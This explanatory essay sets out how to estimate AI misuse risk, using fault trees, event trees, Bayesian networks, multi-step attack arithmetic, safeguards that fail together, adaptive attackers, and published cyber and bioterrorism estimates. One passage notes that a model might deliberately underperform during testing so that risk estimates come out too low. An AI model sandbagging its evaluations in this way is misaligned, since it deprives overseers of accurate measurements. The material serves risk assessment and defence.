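Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will try to use a product for a certain fraud this year, a 10% chance that the safeguards fail to stop them, and a 40% chance that the fraud then works. If a successful fraud causes a loss of $100 million, the expected loss this year is $2 million.

An unmitigated test helps estimate only the third factor, the 40%. The testers make the attempt themselves with the safeguards switched off, so they don't learn how many other people would try or how often the safeguards would fail. The simulated victim loses no money, so they don't learn how much a real victim would lose either. If the test showed that the model succeeds every time, the expected loss would rise to $5 million. If the success rate stayed at 40% but thieves published the model's weights,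 the safeguards would fail every time and the expected loss would rise to $20 million, even before counting the extra people who might then try.

If the third factor were zero, the product would be zero regardless of the other factors, so a rule-out inference doesn't need them.

The second factor needs separate tests. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test safeguards individually and in combination. Testing them individually locates a weakness more precisely, while testing them in combination can reveal problems that appear only when the safeguards work together. Some developers and outside researchers have begun to use such results to estimate residual risk.

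### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

A scenario can have many steps, so analysts use diagrams to track how the steps combine. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use two of these diagrams, fault trees and event trees, on a large scale.

A fault tree starts with the unwanted outcome and works back to its causes. Suppose the outcome is that a determined attacker gets forbidden instructions from a chat service within a year. This happens if the attacker gets past both the model's refusals and the output filter, or if the attacker obtains a copy of the weights. If the chances are 10%, 5% and 0.1%, and the causes are independent, the chance of the outcome is

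1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.05) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.6%

The tree also shows which causes are enough on their own. Theft is one, so even a perfect filter can't bring the chance below 0.1%.

An event tree starts with one event and traces everything that could follow. Suppose a malicious email reaches an employee, who opens the attachment 20% of the time. Security software blocks 80% of the attachments that employees open, and the security team stops half of the intruders who get past the software.

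| Ending | Chance |
|---|---|
| The employee ignores the email | 80% |
| The software blocks the attachment | 20% × 80% = 16% |
| The security team stops the intruder | 20% × 20% × 50% = 2% |
| Nobody stops the intruder | 20% × 20% × 50% = 2% |

Each ending can have its own cost, so event trees are useful when the size of the harm depends on how far things go.

A Bayesian network uses arrows to show which quantities affect which others, and gives each quantity a probability for every combination of its causes. Suppose 10% of attackers are skilled. A skilled attacker has a 50% chance of getting past a product's filter and a 50% chance of getting past its monitoring. For an unskilled attacker, both chances are 5%. Across all attackers, each safeguard fails 9.5% of the time, so someone who simply multiplied the two rates would expect both to fail 0.9% of the time. The network gives

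0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 2.7%

This is three times as high, because the attackers who get past one safeguard are often the skilled ones, who tend to get past the other too. An analyst can also use the network to update an estimate. Once an attacker gets past the filter, the chance that this attacker is skilled rises from 10% to 53%, and the chance that the monitoring will fail rises from 9.5% to 29%.

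Jackson and colleagues point out that a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. The number of probabilities can also grow exponentially with the number of causes, so a quantity with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024.

### A 32-step attack

AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of completing each step in an attack of that length, and one failure ends the attack. The chance of completing it is

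0.9³² ≈ 3.4%

If the attacker can retry each step once, the chance of completing a step rises to 99%, and the chance of completing the attack rises to 72%.

Now suppose each attempt also carries a 2% chance that defenders catch the attacker and end the attack. The attacker completes a step by succeeding at once, or by failing unnoticed and then succeeding:

0.98 × 0.9 + (0.98 × 0.1) × (0.98 × 0.9) ≈ 0.968

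Over 32 steps, this gives the attacker a 36% chance of completing the attack. Even unlimited retries would raise that to only 49%, because each retry gives the defenders another chance to catch the attacker. If they caught the attacker on 10% of attempts instead of 2%, an attacker with one retry per step would complete the attack less than 2% of the time. On a range where no one responds to alarms, testers would measure the 72% and would need to get the chance of detection from another source.

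These calculations are correct if 90% is the chance of completing a step when all the earlier steps have succeeded. Testing each step separately might not measure that. If the same tenth of networks resisted every step and the rest resisted none, each step would succeed 90% of the time in separate tests, but so would the whole attack. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) address this by asking experts to estimate each step's chance of success, assuming the previous steps succeeded.

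### Safeguards that share a weakness

Three safeguards that each fail against 10% of attacks would all fail against 0.1% of them if their failures were independent. But safeguards often share a weakness, so several can fail together for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure. For instance, two filters may have learned from the same examples, and a thief who runs stolen model weights on another computer avoids every filter at once.

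Suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from one shared cause, such as a style of writing that none of the three recognises. All three then fail together 1% of the time for that reason, and each fails for reasons of its own about 9% of the time. The chance that all three fail is

0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 1.1%

This is about eleven times the figure for independent safeguards, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce it only to 1.0%, while halving the probability of the shared cause would reduce it to about 0.6%.

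A developer who tested each safeguard separately would find a 10% failure rate whether or not the safeguards shared a weakness. Testing all three together could show whether they did. If 300 independent attacks all failed, a true rate of 1.1% would be unlikely, because at that rate all 300 would fail less than 4% of the time. Even if 1.1% were accurate, it would apply only to attackers who used the unrecognised style by chance, since an attacker who discovered the style could use it every time.

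Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their inputs are independent, and say this is rarely justified. For example, a language model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Measuring every connection between inputs is a lot of work, because five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45.

The tests can also share a weakness. Murray and colleagues warn that if testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. Adding more scenarios wouldn't correct the error, because every scenario would start from the same scores.

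### Attackers who choose their route

Suppose there are two routes into a system, and attacks succeed 1% of the time by the first and 20% by the second. An analyst who assumes attackers are equally likely to use either route calculates an average success rate of 10.5%. But an attacker who learns which route is better will take the second and succeed 20% of the time.

The average is also a poor guide to defence. Closing the first route would lower it from 10.5% to 10%, but an attacker who had learned to use the second route would still succeed 20% of the time. Cutting the second route's success rate from 20% to 0.5% would lower the average to 0.75%, but attackers would then switch to the first route and succeed 1% of the time.

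The same problem affects the first factor in the risk formula, the chance of an attempt, because it depends on the defence. A terrorist who sees new guards at one building may choose another building or give up, whereas a pump doesn't become more likely to fail because engineers have strengthened the pump next to it. An analyst who treats the chance of an attempt as a fixed input therefore can't reliably use the formula to compare defences.

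*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) notes that experts on terrorism have long debated whether quantitative risk assessment suits their field. It cites works including a 2008 US National Academies report on the government's bioterrorism risk assessment and a 2011 paper by Brown and Cox.

One remedy is to calculate the attacker's choice instead of assuming it. For each possible defence, the analyst works out which route would be best for the attacker and uses that route's success rate. In the example, the success rate is 20% if the defender does nothing, 20% if the defender closes the first route, and 1% if the defender strengthens the second. However, this method assumes that attackers know the success rates. If only 30% of them know which route is better and the rest choose at random, the success rate with no new defence is about 13%.

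Another remedy is to leave out the chance of an attempt and estimate the risk given that someone attacks. This is enough for choosing between two filters that face the same attackers, but deciding whether either filter is worth using also requires the chance of an attempt.

A third approach is to estimate the resources an attacker needs. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez, Popa and others, who identified the steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources and estimated how much AI reduces the resources each step takes. This can be done without forecasting how many people will attack, but estimating the total harm still requires judging how many more people would attack if attacks took fewer resources.

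Jackson and colleagues discuss more ambitious models, which follow an attack over time, include rules for how defenders respond, or simulate many individual attackers and defenders. These would represent adaptation better but require estimates of many more inputs. A simpler model could work if its owners updated it often, but participants in the workshop behind the paper doubted that the field had the resources to do so.

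Murray and colleagues' method partly addresses the objection. They ask experts how many attackers there would be at each level of AI ability, so the number of attempts can rise as models improve. They don't link the number of attackers to the overall chance of success, although they say more people could be expected to try when success is more likely. Suppose a new safeguard halved the chance of success, and half of the attackers gave up because of it. The risk would fall by three quarters, but a model without this link would show it falling by half. If those attackers moved to an unprotected target instead, the model would overstate how much the safeguard reduced the overall risk.

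### Adapting the method to AI

An engineer can assess a power grid's risk by diagramming its generators, lines and transformers, finding a failure rate for each and combining the rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works poorly for a neural network. A network is hard to divide into parts with their own failure rates. Fine-tuning or a new release can change how it behaves, which makes old failure rates unreliable. An AI system may also fail in a way that nobody included in the diagram.

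Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, where there is little historical data. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in a band and write down their evidence and assumptions. This avoids claiming more precision than the evidence supports, but the uncertainty grows quickly when assessors multiply the bands. If three probabilities each lie between 1% and 10%, their product lies between 0.0001% and 0.1%. That range would rule out a risk of 5%, but it would not show whether the risk is above or below 0.01%.

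In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each, they separately estimate the number of attackers, how often each one attacks in a year, the chance of success and the damage. They first use past cases, published statistics and expert review to estimate what these figures would be if attackers got no significant help from AI.

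The calculation then uses scores from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. The highest scores used were 55% on Cybench, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench, by a version of o3. These scores were the calculation's only measurements of AI ability, and both are from 2025.

Experts had to judge what the benchmark scores meant for crime. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark and asked the experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest an AI could do. The experts then estimated, for instance, how likely a criminal group using that AI would be to complete a certain step of an attack. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached did this for ransomware attacks on small companies. Each made 50 estimates for that one scenario,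 in two rounds with a discussion in between. To scale up the process, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make estimates in the roles of five different experts.

A Monte Carlo simulation combined the answers. It repeatedly drew a value for each input from the range one expert gave and calculated the total, to produce a distribution of possible results. In seven of the nine scenarios, the risk was higher with the AI models of the time than without AI.

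Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the details of the study support this advice. For the ransomware scenario, the human estimates in some cases led to an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as Claude's estimates did. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the same expert's figure without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, although some of the nine scenarios depend on it.

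The figures for a world without AI are probably more reliable. In one check, the researchers falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. The check involved only one reviewer, but it suggests that experts can catch bad numbers about familiar kinds of attack. It is not evidence that they could catch a bad estimate of what a future AI model would add.

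The cyber study also assumes that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities, because they have either bypassed the safeguards or modified an open-weight model. This sets the second factor in the risk formula to 100%, so the results estimate the harm from unprotected models. If one company's safeguards stopped nine attempts in ten, its product might add about a tenth as much harm. But the total harm might not fall at all if the blocked attackers could use an equally capable open-weight model.

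### From a laboratory result to expected deaths

Righetti's report, published by the research organisation GovAI, works through one example of calculating a number of deaths from a test result. In the example, an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

The calculation starts with a hypothetical test result. Righetti supposes that a randomised trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a virus as complex as influenza. He also supposes that an expert panel judges that AI helps to produce satisfactory attack plans. The table shows the main inputs for this group of graduates.

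| Input | Without this AI help | With it | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | About 20 million | About 20 million | A rough count |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | About 1% | About 11% | First figure judged, increase supposed |
| Share of those able who would try in a year | About 0.03 per million | About 0.06 per million | Judged |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | About 20% | About 20% | Judged |
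| Deaths if it does | About 2.5 million | About 2.5 million | Judged |

The calculation also covers biologists with laboratory PhDs and a third group of about 200 million people, and allows for the chance that someone stops the attempt. Righetti based the judgements on past cases, comparisons with other kinds of events, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

Only the second row would come from a test of AI, and nobody has obtained the result Righetti assumes. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no sign of such an increase, though it was too small to rule out a large benefit.

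In Righetti's estimate, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These totals come from simulations over a range of values for each input, so multiplying the rounded figures in the table doesn't reproduce them. The expected deaths are an average, not a forecast for a typical year, because nearly every year would have no such epidemic but a single one could kill millions.

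Righetti's 90% intervals for the yearly chance are wide, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. At the median, they estimated that the yearly chance would rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. These estimates are fairly close to Righetti's, but the reviewers were responding to that analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would have been.

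Even this modest disagreement could change a decision. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion and concludes that an AI with these abilities would meet the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework. The reviewers' medians imply about 6,000 additional deaths, or about $50 billion at the same value per death, which is half of Righetti's threshold.

Like the cyber study, Righetti's estimate assumes no further mitigations. It covers only one kind of attack, so Righetti suggests treating it as a lower bound on the total biological risk from an AI with these abilities.

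### Precise numbers and vague words

Critics say such estimates look far more exact than they are. Small errors in the inputs can become large errors in the result. In the 32-step attack without retries, an 85% chance of completing each step gives a 0.6% chance of completing the whole attack, while a 95% chance per step gives 19%. Few experts could say which per-step estimate was right. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants were sceptical of complex models because extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

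Some of the errors also tend to make the estimates too low. Murray and colleagues count about 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method in their scheme, but the cyber study models nine scenarios, and the total leaves out the risk from the others. They also acknowledge that their ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so the ranges probably underestimate risks in which a few extreme events cause most of the damage. The worst case could therefore be far above the top of a published range.

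The argument for using numbers is that people who decide whether to release a model have to judge its risk anyway. If they avoid numbers, they still rely on an estimate, but nobody else can examine it. Murray and colleagues add that a vague prediction is hard to prove wrong. A developer who says AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime can claim to be right after almost any outcome, but one who predicts ten times as much damage will have to review the estimate if damage stays level.

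This reply is convincing for common crimes. Security companies see many ransomware attacks each year, and Murray and colleagues say one of their models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, attacks will increase enough for those companies to notice. It would still be hard to prove that AI caused the increase, because AI and crime are both changing quickly.

The reply is much weaker for a rare catastrophe. If the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker is 0.15%, the chance of ten years without one is about 98.5%, and if the yearly chance is 1.0%, it is still about 90%. Ten years without such an epidemic would therefore provide almost no evidence about which estimate was right. Waiting for the evidence would also defeat the purpose of the estimate, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

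For rare events, the better argument for using numbers is that people can see where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may have different reasons. If one thinks three people in a hundred million would try to make a virus and the other thinks thirty would, they know which estimate to discuss. Righetti published the calculation as a web page where readers can enter their own values.

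Comparisons are often more reliable than totals. Righetti's calculation uses the same toll for an epidemic with and without AI help. If the true toll were a fifth of the estimate, both totals would fall to a fifth, and AI help would still multiply the risk by about seven. Jackson and colleagues suggest that two models might give very different figures for yearly damage but still identify the same one of three safeguards as the most helpful. A developer could reasonably act on that shared result.

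Jackson and colleagues argue that using a total to show that a product is below a risk threshold may require cautious assumptions and an upper limit on the risk. They say most current methods may provide only a lower limit. An estimate whose range includes the threshold can't show whether the risk is below it. If most of the uncertainty came from how many people would try to misuse the model and how often the safeguards would stop them, better tests of the unprotected model would narrow the range only slightly.
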